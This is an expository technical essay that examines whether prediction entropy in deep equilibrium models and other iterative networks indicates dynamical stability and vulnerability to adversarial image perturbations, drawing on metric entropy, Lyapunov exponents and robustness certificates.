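# Prediction entropy in iterative neural networks as a sign of stability and of adversarial vulnerability

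## Iterative models, prediction entropy and adversarial attacks

An iterative neural network repeatedly applies the same transformation to an internal state, receiving the input again at every step. In image classification, the network can compute provisional class probabilities from the state after each step. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one class dominates and high when several classes are about equally likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, proposed that high entropy in the provisional predictions is a sign of unstable computation, and that lowering it makes the network harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause a misclassification.

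### Iterative models and deep equilibrium models

Most image classifiers are stacks of different layers, each with its own weights. An iterative model has one layer, or one small block of layers, and reuses it:

z[t+1] = f(z[t]; x), starting at z[0] = 0

Here x is the input, f is the transformation with its learned weights, and z[t] is the internal state after t steps, a long list of numbers. The state starts as all zeros for every image, so all the network's information about the image comes from x. The states before the final one are called intermediate states.

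An example with a single number as the state shows how iteration can converge or diverge. If f(z; x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1, the states starting from 0 are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is a fixed point because f(2; 1) = 2. Each step halves the distance between any two states. A map that shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor is a contraction, and *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives the standard result that repeating such a map leads to the fixed point from any starting state. If 0.5 is replaced with 2, the states are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A fixed point still exists at −1, but the states move away from it.

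A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) takes the fixed point itself as the network's output:

z* = f(z*; x)

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced the design as the limit of a network with infinitely many identical layers. They find this limit by applying a numerical root-finder to g(z) = f(z; x) − z, which is zero exactly at a fixed point, rather than by applying the layer over and over. They used Broyden's method, which keeps a running estimate of how g responds to changes in z and uses it to choose each step towards the root. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) notes that Anderson's method, which needs less computation, has since become popular.

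In the one-number example, with a full step size, Broyden's method first moves from 0 to 1, just as plain repetition does. It then fits a straight line through the two computed values of g and reaches 2 at the second step. In the runaway example, it reaches −1, also at the second step. A solver can therefore find a fixed point that plain repetition would never reach, so its convergence is weak evidence that the repeated step is stable.

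Convergence is not guaranteed in a real DEQ either. Bai, Kolter and Koltun "hypothesize and observe" that certain transformations converge, but do not prove it. They stop the solver when g is close enough to zero or when it reaches its iteration limit. A variant called the monotone DEQ does guarantee convergence by restricting the layer's weights, but the 2023 proposal is about general DEQs, which have no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues run Broyden's method for eight iterations and treat the eighth state as z*. Their intermediate states are the solver's states, which after the first step may differ from those produced by applying the layer repeatedly.

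### Reading a prediction from an unfinished computation

A classifier's head is a small final layer that turns the network's last representation into one score per class. In a DEQ, every state has the same shape as the fixed point, so the head can be applied to any of them.

An ordinary residual network (ResNet), the usual comparison in this literature, works in stages that shrink the image and add channels. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a ResNet-18 with 64 channels in its first stage and 512 in its last, for use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's head takes 512 averaged values, one per channel, so its input shape matches layers in the last stage but not earlier ones. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, one has to attach an extra head and train it.

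The DEQs in the 2023 study are multiscale models, a type designed for images (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2020, *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*). They also handle several resolutions, four in this case, but keep them side by side in one state and update them all at each step. The head merges all four, which are available at every iteration.

The head can produce a prediction from an intermediate state, but that prediction may not be meaningful. Standard training computes the loss only from the final state, so it does not directly train the head to give sensible probabilities earlier. At z[0], the prediction is the same for every image. In the multiscale design, the input enters only at the highest resolution, so the lower resolutions start with no information about it. An early prediction can therefore be vague simply because the computation has barely begun.

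### Prediction entropy

The head's raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them to probabilities: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. The prediction entropy of a state is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the classes. (Yang and colleagues call p the "logits" in their definition, but the formula requires probabilities.)

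With three classes and natural logarithms, a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.02 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11. An uncertain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of about 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 = 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the maximum is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

H does not depend on which class is most probable, so a network that gives 0.98 to the wrong answer has the same entropy, 0.11, as it would if that answer were right. H does depend on the scale of the logits, although the classification does not. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.04. Scaling all of a network's logits this way would lower its entropy on practically every input without changing any classification.

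### Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies, although it is close to one that the network classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10, "close" usually means that the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range, so a colour value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Such a change is hard to see, but the attacker can choose it separately for each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image.

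Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic attack. It computes how the network's loss (its training error) responds to each pixel value, moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the limit where it has strayed out, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

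x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the pull back inside the limit. PGD-10 is PGD with ten such steps.

The effectiveness of PGD depends on settings such as the step size, and a careless choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the evaluator does not need to tune. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and the Square attack. Square tries random changes to the input and uses the model's output scores, rather than gradients, to decide which to keep. The standard version allows up to 5,000 queries.

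Adversarial training is the main defence against adversarial attacks. One form, PGD-AT, replaces each training image with a version perturbed by PGD and trains the network to classify it correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem, in which the inner step finds the perturbation with the highest loss and the outer step finds the weights that minimise that loss. TRADES uses two terms, one that rewards correct answers on clean images and one that penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy.

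Many defences have looked strong only because nobody attacked them properly. A common cause is gradient obfuscation, in which the attack's gradients are useless or misleading, so it fails even though adversarial examples exist within the limit. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The logit rescaling described above can cause this problem. When it pushes the probability of the correct class to almost exactly 1, as Croce and Hein explain, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Low prediction entropy alone can therefore make a model look robust, which is a reason to be careful with any defence that works by lowering it.

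DEQs have their own form of gradient obfuscation. The usual gradient for a DEQ depends only on the fixed point, not on the states the solver passed through to reach it. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) considered a defence that stops the solver early and classifies from an intermediate state, so a gradient taken at the fixed point does not match the state being classified. They therefore used an intermediate-state attack. One version starts from a chosen intermediate state, applies f a few more times in a form that can be differentiated exactly, and uses the gradient of that short computation to perturb the image.

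### The 2023 proposal and its three claims

Yang and colleagues observed that adversarial training constrains only the final state of a DEQ, so the intermediate states can drift when someone perturbs the input. They used prediction entropy as a sign of this drift because a flat distribution, which has high entropy, means that the prediction is unsettled, and because in dynamical systems theory a quantity also called entropy rises with instability. At test time, they therefore adjust the input slightly while the solver is running to lower the prediction entropy. They also changed adversarial training to compute the loss at randomly chosen intermediate states as well as at the last one.

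Part of the argument is algebraic. Suppose f is applied repeatedly in two runs, one on a clean image and one on a perturbed copy. Both runs start from the same zero state, so the gap between their states is initially zero. At each later step, the gap is at most the sum of two terms: the effect of the changed input on that step and the effect of f on the previous gap. If the changed input can shift one step by at most d, and f multiplies the previous gap by at most q, where q < 1, the gap never exceeds d/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, this bound is 2d. If f enlarges gaps, this argument gives no fixed bound. The inequality therefore ties stability to the distance between clean and perturbed states, but it does not involve entropy. The proposal introduces entropy separately, combining three claims about it that can be true or false independently.

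One claim is that entropy measures stability. Yang and colleagues cite the result that a dynamical system with higher entropy has larger Lyapunov exponents (the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate) and is therefore "more inclined to be unstable". That result concerns metric entropy, the rate at which a system's trajectories generate new information over time, whereas prediction entropy is calculated from a single state using a particular prediction head. Whether prediction entropy can stand in for metric entropy is a mathematical question that measurements of robust accuracy cannot settle.

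Another claim is that entropy predicts vulnerability. Yang and colleagues infer that runs with high prediction entropy are "prone to give incorrect predictions". This is a statistical claim that could hold even in a perfectly stable network, for instance because a limited perturbation often moves an image only just across the border between two classes, where the probabilities are nearly even. It could mean that attacked images show higher entropy than clean ones or, more strongly, that the entropy of a clean image predicts whether an attack on it will succeed. Comparing clean images with attacked ones does not test the stronger claim.

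The claim that lowering entropy reduces vulnerability has practical consequences, but it is causal, so a correlation between entropy and successful attacks cannot establish it. Multiplying the logits by five, for example, lowers entropy without correcting any mistakes. Lowering entropy could also reduce vulnerability for reasons unrelated to dynamical systems, if the procedure used happens to undo part of the attacker's perturbation. Testing the claim requires intervening on the entropy and then running an adaptive attack on the altered network.

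## What entropy measures in a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule f that turns each state into the next. The repeated step of an iterative network is such a rule if the input stays fixed. The orbit of a state z is the sequence z, f(z), f(f(z)) and so on. The theorems behind the 2023 proposal concern metric entropy, or Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which depends on both a rule and a probability distribution over its states.

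### Metric entropy

Young's *Entropy in Dynamical Systems* defines metric entropy in stages, which the doubling map can illustrate. The map's states are the numbers from 0 up to 1, and each step doubles the state and drops the whole-number part, so f(z) = 2z mod 1. The orbit of 0.3 begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4.

The definition starts from an invariant measure μ, a probability distribution that one step of the rule leaves unchanged. For example, the uniform distribution is invariant under doubling. The states that land in an interval of length 0.1 come from two intervals of length 0.05 each, so the probability of landing there is still 0.1.

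A partition α divides the states into finitely many cells. The address of a state is the cell that contains it. The entropy of the partition, H(α), is the Shannon entropy of the cells' probabilities under μ. It measures the average uncertainty about the address of a randomly drawn state. If the cells are the left half (L) and the right half (R) of the interval, each has probability 1/2, and H(α) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

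Following the orbit for n steps gives a sequence of n addresses. The first three for 0.3 are L, R, L, and every state from 0.25 up to 0.375 has the same three. There are eight possible three-step sequences, each with probability 1/8, so their entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.079, or 0.693 per step. In general, the entropy of f relative to the partition is

h(f, α) = lim (1/n) H(n-step addresses), as n → ∞

Young notes that this limit is also the uncertainty that remains about the next address once all the earlier ones are known.

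The entropy h(f, α) depends on the partition α. With a single cell that contains every state, all orbits have the same addresses and the entropy is 0. Metric entropy is therefore the supremum (the least upper bound) of h(f, α) over all finite partitions. For the doubling map, the partition into two halves attains this supremum. Its address sequence gives the binary digits of the starting state, so the full sequence identifies that state. Cutting the interval into quarters raises the entropy of a single address to ln 4 ≈ 1.386, but each address shares a binary digit with the next. There are therefore only 2^(n+1) possible sequences of n addresses, and the entropy per step, (n + 1) ln 2 / n, still approaches ln 2.

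The entropy of a single address can be far from the entropy rate, as the rule f(z) = z shows. With the uniform distribution and the same two halves, the entropy of a single address is again ln 2. But this rule leaves every state where it is, so the only possible sequences are LLL… and RRR…. The entropy of the whole sequence therefore stays at ln 2 however long the orbit is, and the entropy rate is 0.

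### Typical orbits and all orbits

Metric entropy, h, also indicates how many address sequences are typical, since the number of typical n-step sequences grows roughly like e^(nh). Young's example is a series of coin tosses, in which one step of the rule deletes the first toss and moves the others forward. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the metric entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325. By this estimate, only around 10^14 of the about 1.3 × 10^30 possible sequences of 100 tosses are typical.

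Topological entropy counts all distinguishable orbits, typical or not, and requires no probability distribution. For a resolution ε, let N(n, ε) be the largest number of n-step orbits such that any two are more than ε apart at some step. The topological entropy is the growth rate of log N(n, ε) per step as n increases, in the limit as ε goes to 0. For coin tosses it is ln 2, whatever the bias of the coin.

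By the variational principle, the topological entropy of a continuous map on a compact space (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded set) is the supremum of its metric entropy over all invariant measures. For sequences of coin tosses, a fair coin attains this supremum, while a biased coin gives a lower metric entropy. The same map can therefore have different metric entropies under different invariant measures, so "the entropy of the system" is ambiguous until someone specifies the measure.

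### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny displacement v from the state z grows or shrinks:

λ(z, v) = lim (1/n) log |Dfⁿ(z) v|, as n → ∞

Here Dfⁿ(z) is the matrix of derivatives of n steps of f, the product of the one-step matrices along the orbit. A system with N-dimensional states has N exponents, counting repeated values. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, explains that the linearised rule turns a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and that the exponents are the growth rates of its axes.

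Oseledets's theorem guarantees that the limits defining the Lyapunov exponents exist for almost every state under an invariant measure. If the measure is also ergodic, meaning that every set of states closed under the dynamics has probability 0 or 1, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state.

The derivative of the doubling map is 2 everywhere, so its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Two orbits that start a millionth apart are about a thousandth apart after ten steps. After twenty, the same calculation puts them more than 1 apart, which is impossible on an interval of length 1. Young (2013) points out in *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents* that a positive exponent describes the separation of orbits only while they remain very close.

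### How the exponents limit the entropy

The Brin–Katok formula expresses metric entropy through distances instead of partitions. Let B(z, n, ε) be the set of states whose orbits stay within ε of the orbit of z for n steps. If f is a continuous map on a compact space and μ is ergodic, then for almost every z

h = lim(ε→0) limsup(n→∞) −(1/n) log μ(B(z, n, ε))

Entropy is thus the rate at which the probability of staying close falls. Joining the ends of the interval into a circle makes the doubling map continuous. For small ε, each extra step halves the set of starting states that stay within ε of a given orbit, so the entropy is again ln 2.

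Since diverging orbits cause this loss of companions, one would expect entropy to depend on the positive exponents. Ruelle's inequality makes the connection precise:

h ≤ sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents

Each exponent counts as many times as it occurs, and if the measure is not ergodic, the right-hand side is an average over states. Young's 2013 review gives the result for any invariant measure with compact support if f is invertible and both f and its inverse are twice continuously differentiable. *Pesin entropy formula* (Hasselblatt and Pesin, 2008) gives a version for compact spaces that requires slightly less smoothness.

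The sum includes only positive exponents, so strong contraction in one direction does not offset expansion in another. If no exponent is positive, the entropy is 0.

Pesin's formula replaces the inequality with an equality when μ is equivalent to ordinary volume, meaning that the same sets have zero probability and zero volume. Many systems that contract towards an attractor have no such measure, because the attractor has zero volume. The equality can still hold for these systems. When the largest exponent is positive, it holds if and only if μ is a Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure, which has a probability density along the expanding directions but can be concentrated on a set of zero volume. According to Hasselblatt and Pesin, Sinai surmised the equality around 1966, and Margulis proved the inequality for volume-preserving systems but didn't publish it. Pesin then proved the reverse inequality,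 and Ruelle later published the general version of Margulis's result.

The inequality can be strict because some expansion produces no entropy. Young illustrates this with the horseshoe map, which stretches a square, bends it and lays it back across itself, so that parts land outside the original square. Some points never leave the square, and their orbits move between two strips like the tosses of a fair coin, with entropy ln 2. If the map stretches the square by a factor of 3, the positive exponent is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Young calls the surplus "wasted expansion" because it carries points out of the square and adds no uncertainty about those that remain. Ledrappier and Young account for the difference exactly by multiplying the exponent by the fractal dimension of the measure in the expanding direction. Here, that dimension is ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63, and 0.63 × 1.099 ≈ 0.69, which matches the entropy,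 ln 2.

### A chaotic map, a contraction and a saddle

The doubling map has a Lyapunov exponent and a metric entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693. The theorems for invertible maps do not cover it because it is not invertible, but a result in Young's 2013 review does. If all exponents have the same positive value λ, the entropy is λ times the dimension of the measure. The uniform distribution on an interval has dimension 1, so the entropy equals the exponent. All of the expansion produces new information, at a rate of one binary digit per step.

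The contraction f(z) = 0.5z + 1 has the fixed point 2 and the Lyapunov exponent ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. Each step halves the width of any distribution, so the only invariant measure places all the probability on the fixed point. For any partition, one address sequence then has probability 1, so the metric entropy is 0 rather than −0.693.

The map f(u, v) = (2u, 0.5v) has a saddle at the origin, a fixed point with exponents 0.693 and −0.693. The origin is unstable, so an orbit that starts with u equal to one millionth has u greater than 1 after twenty steps. Yet the measure concentrated on the origin has entropy 0 because, as in the contraction, the address never changes. Ruelle's inequality holds, since 0 is less than 0.693, but Pesin's equality fails because a single point has no density along the expanding direction. The instability appears instead in the escape rate, the rate at which a cloud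 of starting states leaves the neighbourhood of the fixed point. Young gives this rate as the logarithm of the expanding multiplier, here ln 2, so about half of the remaining cloud leaves at each step.

Ruelle's inequality implies that a system with positive metric entropy has at least one positive exponent and is therefore unstable. Zero metric entropy does not establish stability, since the stable contraction and the unstable saddle both have it. This matters in practice for deep equilibrium models because the solver can reach an unstable fixed point with zero entropy, as it did at −1 in the earlier runaway example.

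Entropy also cannot rank systems that settle. Contractions with factors of 0.5 and 0.99 both have entropy 0, but their exponents are about −0.693 and −0.010. The earlier bound on the gap between clean and perturbed states, d/(1 − q), is 2d for the first contraction and 100d for the second.

When a horseshoe coexists with a stable fixed point, almost every orbit may wander erratically for a long time before it converges, which Young describes as transient chaos. The topological entropy is then at least ln 2, because it counts the orbits inside the horseshoe, but the metric entropy at the fixed point is 0. Clark mentions a suggestion that looped reasoning models, which repeatedly update a hidden state until it encodes a solution, become transiently chaotic on harder tasks. Long-run metric entropy would not detect this behaviour in any network that eventually converges.

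### Entropy rates of recurrent networks that do not settle

Metric entropy is more informative about networks whose states keep moving. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, studied a standard model from theoretical neuroscience with N units and random connections. One step of the model is

z_i ← (1 − Δt) z_i + Δt Σ_j J_ij tanh(z_j)

where z_i is the state of unit i and J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The connection strengths are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√N, so g sets the overall coupling strength. When N is large, the state decays to zero if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. A small Δt approximates continuous time, and Δt = 1 removes the leftover part of the old state.

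Engelken and colleagues calculated the Lyapunov exponents by following a set of perpendicular displacement vectors along an orbit. They multiplied the vectors by the derivative matrix at each step, regularly restored them to unit length and right angles, and averaged the logarithms of the stretching factors. They took the sum of the positive exponents as the entropy rate. This sum is an upper bound on the metric entropy by Ruelle's inequality, and the two are equal only if the measure is SRB (Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen). They state this condition but do not prove it for these networks. They describe the exponents as the only known general way to calculate the entropy of a high-dimensional differentiable system. Estimating it from sampled states is impractical because the data needed grow exponentially with the dimension of the attractor.

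The entropy rate was zero for g up to 1 and positive above that. At g = 10, the entropy rate grew in proportion to the number of units over two orders of magnitude, while the largest Lyapunov exponent quickly levelled off. So a chaotic network with twice as many units has about twice the entropy rate, although nearby states separate no faster.

Entropy and the largest exponent can move in opposite directions. With Δt = 1, stronger coupling kept raising the largest exponent, but eventually left so few positive exponents that their sum fell. Engelken and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of inhibitory units with a threshold-linear (ReLU) response, max(z, 0). Higher entropy is therefore an unreliable sign of faster separation, even among chaotic networks.

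Input and training can remove the chaos. When Engelken and colleagues drove each unit with its own fixed sequence of random noise, the entropy rate fell as the noise grew stronger and eventually reached zero. Different starting states then converged to the same moving trajectory, which depended only on the input. An image classifier's input stays constant over the iterations, so this result does not directly apply to it. They also trained a chaotic network of 200 units to produce a sine wave. Its state settled into a repeating cycle, and both the largest exponent and the entropy became zero. When they compared training methods on a task with a changing oscillation, full-FORCE gave a more negative largest exponent than the alternatives. Such a difference would not show up in the entropy of networks whose exponents are all negative.

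Two papers from October 2026 replace part of this simulation work with theory. Clark derived the full set of exponents for the same model in the limit of infinitely many units, a problem that had been open since 1988. The language model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation, and Clark then worked out a clearer one with help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The predicted entropy rates agree closely with simulations of 4,096 units and confirm that entropy grows in proportion to network size. The derivation assumes that two limits can be exchanged, so it is not a rigorous proof.

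Clark's formulas also apply to networks that settle. With Δt = 1 and g below 1, the largest exponent is ln g, which is −0.693 for g = 0.5 and −0.105 for g = 0.9. The entropy is zero in both cases.

In *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*, Wang and Dai (2026) obtained overlapping results by a different method, also with the help of a language model. At g = 2.5, their predictions for the number and sum of the positive exponents were within about 3% of simulation. They call this sum the metric entropy only when the hypotheses of Pesin's formula hold.

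Wang and Dai also tested how much of the instability depends on timing. They generated a history of how strongly each unit responds to small changes, then replayed it three times as fast. This shortens the time over which successive derivative matrices resemble each other, but leaves their statistics at any single moment unchanged. With 4,096 units and g = 1.3, the average number of positive exponents fell from 10.0 to 2.5. The experiment used only four random connection matrices at each network size, and the replayed system is an artificial linear one, not a functioning network. Still, the result shows that the statistics at any single moment do not determine how many directions are unstable.

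Even a full set of Lyapunov exponents describes only infinitesimal displacements. Engelken and colleagues caution that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity, so a larger push can move the state from one to another even when every exponent is negative. Clark cites a related phenomenon in networks of spiking neurons, called stable chaos, where tiny disturbances die out but removing a single spike changes the subsequent activity. An adversarial perturbation is small but finite, so negative exponents alone do not rule out a large effect.

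## Whether prediction entropy can stand in for dynamical entropy

Prediction entropy and the entropy of a partition both have the form −Σ p log p. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues use this resemblance to argue that a DEQ with lower prediction entropy should have smaller Lyapunov exponents and be more robust.

### The argument in Appendix B

The argument treats the DEQ's states as the states of a dynamical system and divides them into C cells, one for each class. It replaces μ(X_i), the probability of cell i, with the probability that the classification head gives to class i. The entropy of the partition then becomes the prediction entropy.

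Yang and colleagues identify the solver's states with an orbit and define metric entropy from the sequence of cells that the orbit visits. They use the Brin–Katok formula to account for perturbations. They reason that if perturbed runs stay close to the clean run, the set B(z, n, ε) of points whose orbits stay near that of z has a larger probability, so the formula gives a lower entropy. By Pesin's formula, lower entropy means a smaller sum of positive Lyapunov exponents. They equate smaller exponents with stability, and stability with robustness, citing earlier work on robust neural models.

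The conclusion follows only if prediction entropy tracks metric entropy, metric entropy tracks the exponents, and the exponents track the effect of an attack.

### Class probabilities and cell probabilities

In Young's definition, μ(X_i) is the probability that a state drawn at random from μ lies in cell i. The head instead computes its probability for class i from a single state, which lies in exactly one cell.

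The contraction f(z) = 0.5z + 1 shows the difference. If the head gives the positive class the probability sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the two cells are the positive and negative numbers. At the fixed point, 2, the class probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the prediction entropy is 0.365. The only invariant measure puts all its probability on this point, so the positive cell has probability 1 and the entropy of the partition is 0. The head's probabilities also change from state to state (at z = 1, the positive class gets 0.731), whereas an invariant measure is a single distribution for the whole system.

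One could instead take the cell probabilities from many images, but the partition's entropy can then be high when prediction entropy is low. For example, if a classifier sorts a balanced set of images into ten classes with near certainty, the prediction entropy of each image is close to 0, while the partition has the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, because the images are spread evenly over the cells.

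The Brin–Katok formula requires more than cell probabilities in any case. When ε is small, the ball B(z, n, ε) usually lies inside a single cell, and the C class probabilities do not determine how much of that cell's probability the ball contains. Yang and colleagues also omit the limit ε → 0 and use the entropy relative to the class partition instead of the supremum over all partitions. That version is false in general. For the doubling map with a single cell, the entropy relative to the partition is 0, but the formula gives ln 2.

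There is also a mismatch in what varies. B(z, n, ε) contains different starting states under one rule. An attacker changes the input, and so the rule, while both runs start from the same zero state. Counting the input as part of the state repairs this:

F(z, x) = (f(z; x), x)

The clean and perturbed runs now start from two nearby states of the same system, (0, x) and (0, x + δ). But if f is a contraction in z and changes at a bounded rate with x, two orbits of F never move further apart than some fixed multiple of their initial distance. The number of distinguishable orbits then stays bounded as n grows, so its logarithm divided by n goes to 0, and the entropy is 0. This is true whatever the size of the multiple, even though the multiple limits how far an attack can move the final state.

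### Entropy at an attracting fixed point

Yang and colleagues point out that the orbit's limit is the DEQ's equilibrium, and they treat metric entropy as informative about behaviour there. But if every orbit converges to a fixed point, the metric entropy is 0 whatever the head predicts. They report that the solver converged for both clean and perturbed images, with similar distributions of the remaining error. If plain repetition would also converge in both cases, the metric entropy is 0 for both, so it cannot explain a difference in their prediction entropies.

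The condition for Pesin's formula fails at an attracting fixed point, because a measure on a single point is not equivalent to volume. The equality still holds, but only because both sides are 0, so a DEQ at such a point has no metric entropy to reduce.

The definition also involves a limit over infinitely many steps, while the solver takes eight. The argument still fails without the limit. A single image with a zero starting state produces only one sequence of eight addresses, so the entropy is 0. For a balanced set of images in ten classes whose predictions are correct at every step, the eight-step sequences have an entropy of ln 10, or 0.288 per step, even though no state ever moves to another cell. The solver also computes its states with Broyden's method rather than by applying f repeatedly, so they are not an orbit of f.

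### Lyapunov exponents and the effect of an attack

Even if prediction entropy did reveal the Lyapunov exponents, they would not determine how much an attack moves the output of a DEQ. For example, the map f(z) = 0.5z + x is a contraction with exponent −0.693, while f(z) = −2z + x is unstable, with exponent 0.693. With x = 1, iterating the unstable map from 0 gives 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, but a solver can still find its fixed point, x/3. If an attacker changes x by ε, the contraction's fixed point, 2x, moves by 2ε, while the unstable map's fixed point moves by only ε/3.

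Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, prove a general result that covers both maps. They replace the usual measure of contraction with a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which takes account of the direction in which a map pushes two states as well as the distance. For a straight-line map of one variable, this constant is just the slope. If it is below 1, the fixed point exists, is unique, and moves by at most

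Lx ε / (1 − slope)

where Lx is the largest effect of a unit change in the input on one step. For the two maps above, this gives exactly 2ε and ε/3. The unstable map passes the test because a slope of −2 is below 1, though repeating it diverges. Taking a partial step, from z to (1 − s)z + s f(z) with s small enough, makes the iteration converge to the same fixed point.

So a network can have positive exponents even if its fixed point barely changes with the input. The exponents still matter for a network whose output is taken after plain iteration, and for the reliability of a solver.

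### The analogy as an inspiration

These gaps are less serious if Appendix B is only a source of ideas, and some of the paper's wording supports that reading. Yang and colleagues write "Inspired by this" when they introduce prediction entropy, and they end the appendix by saying that the correlations "motivate" them to observe and reduce it. Elsewhere, though, they call reducing metric entropy "equivalent to" reducing the sum of the exponents, which is a mathematical claim. If the analogy is only inspiration, it doesn't need a proof, but then only the experiments support the defence.

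A weaker version of the analogy, for networks of finite depth, has some empirical support. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) measured how much the layers of a trained feed-forward network stretch a tiny change in the input. Their exponent is the logarithm of the largest stretching factor, divided by the number of layers. Unlike metric entropy, it does not require an infinite limit, and it can differ from image to image.

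In a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits to 98.88% accuracy, images with larger exponents had higher error rates and higher predictive entropy. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the class boundaries, where a small change in the input has to produce a large change in the output. They also tracked an attack that gradually turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. An image that an attacker has pushed well into the wrong class can therefore have a small exponent.

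This correlation supports only limited conclusions about the DEQ proposal. Storm and colleagues computed the entropy from the average prediction of ten networks, so it includes disagreement between networks as well as the uncertainty of each. Their layers have different weights and do not settle to a fixed point. In their two-dimensional test problem, the ridges of large exponents along the class boundary faded as the layers became wider, although the networks still classified accurately.

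In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) work out when such ridges should appear. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction. The best classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has a logit proportional to the distance from the boundary, so the logit is equally sensitive to the input everywhere. The probability is most sensitive at the boundary, but only because the sigmoid is steepest there. Training the logit with squared error instead produces a ridge in the logit itself, at the same boundary.

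The link is even weaker in the hidden layers, where Storm and colleagues took their measurements. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden values, of which the classifier uses only one. The largest stretching factor in the hidden layer is 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it, because the unused value changes rapidly there. The prediction entropy is 0.693 at the boundary and 0.626 at the second point, so the point with more stretching has the lower entropy.

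They also fine-tuned a small network on a two-dimensional data set to concentrate hidden stretching at the boundary. Afterwards, 0.12% of test points stretched more than the nearest boundary point, compared with 19.20% in a copy that continued ordinary training. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, so much of a network's internal sensitivity can change with little effect on its decisions.

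With three classes, even the sensitivity of the probabilities can be lowest at the boundary. In a symmetric Gaussian model, this happens wherever the two leading classes tie at a probability below about 0.379. For example, at a boundary point with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, moving straight away from the boundary on either side lowers the entropy and raises the sensitivity.

### A radius within which the prediction cannot change

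A bound on vulnerability has to combine the model's response to the input with the lead of the winning class. Lipschitz constants can describe the response. A function has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the corresponding inputs. Let Lz < 1 be the constant of f with respect to the state, and Lx its constant with respect to the input.

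Suppose an attacker changes the input by an amount of size ε. The earlier bound on the gap between clean and perturbed states, d/(1 − q), applies with d = Lx ε and q = Lz, so the fixed point moves by at most Lx ε / (1 − Lz). Now let Lh be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between any two logits, as a function of the state. The winner's lead over each rival can shrink by at most Lh Lx ε / (1 − Lz). If the logit margin, its lead over the runner-up, is m, the prediction cannot change while

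ε < m(1 − Lz) / (Lh Lx)

Jafarpour and colleagues use a version of this certificate that bounds each logit separately. Two logits can move in opposite directions, so their version requires each bound to stay within half the margin. Using a constant for logit differences removes the factor of one half.

Luo and Yu (2026) prove in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* that if an update can change the difference between any two scores by up to r, the winner is certain to stay the same if and only if its lead, the margin m, is greater than r. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the winner nor the margin. No other feature of the probabilities, including their entropy, improves this worst-case guarantee.

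Actual changes are often less damaging than the worst case. Luo and Yu looked for the earliest depth at which such a test would have guaranteed the final answer of two language models that repeat a block of layers. When they accounted for the actual direction of the score changes and for which rival gained most, the guarantee came earlier by 22.5% to 34.4% of the total depth. The comparison was possible only after each run had finished, and it covered 32 questions per task, but it suggests that a network can be considerably more robust than its certified radius.

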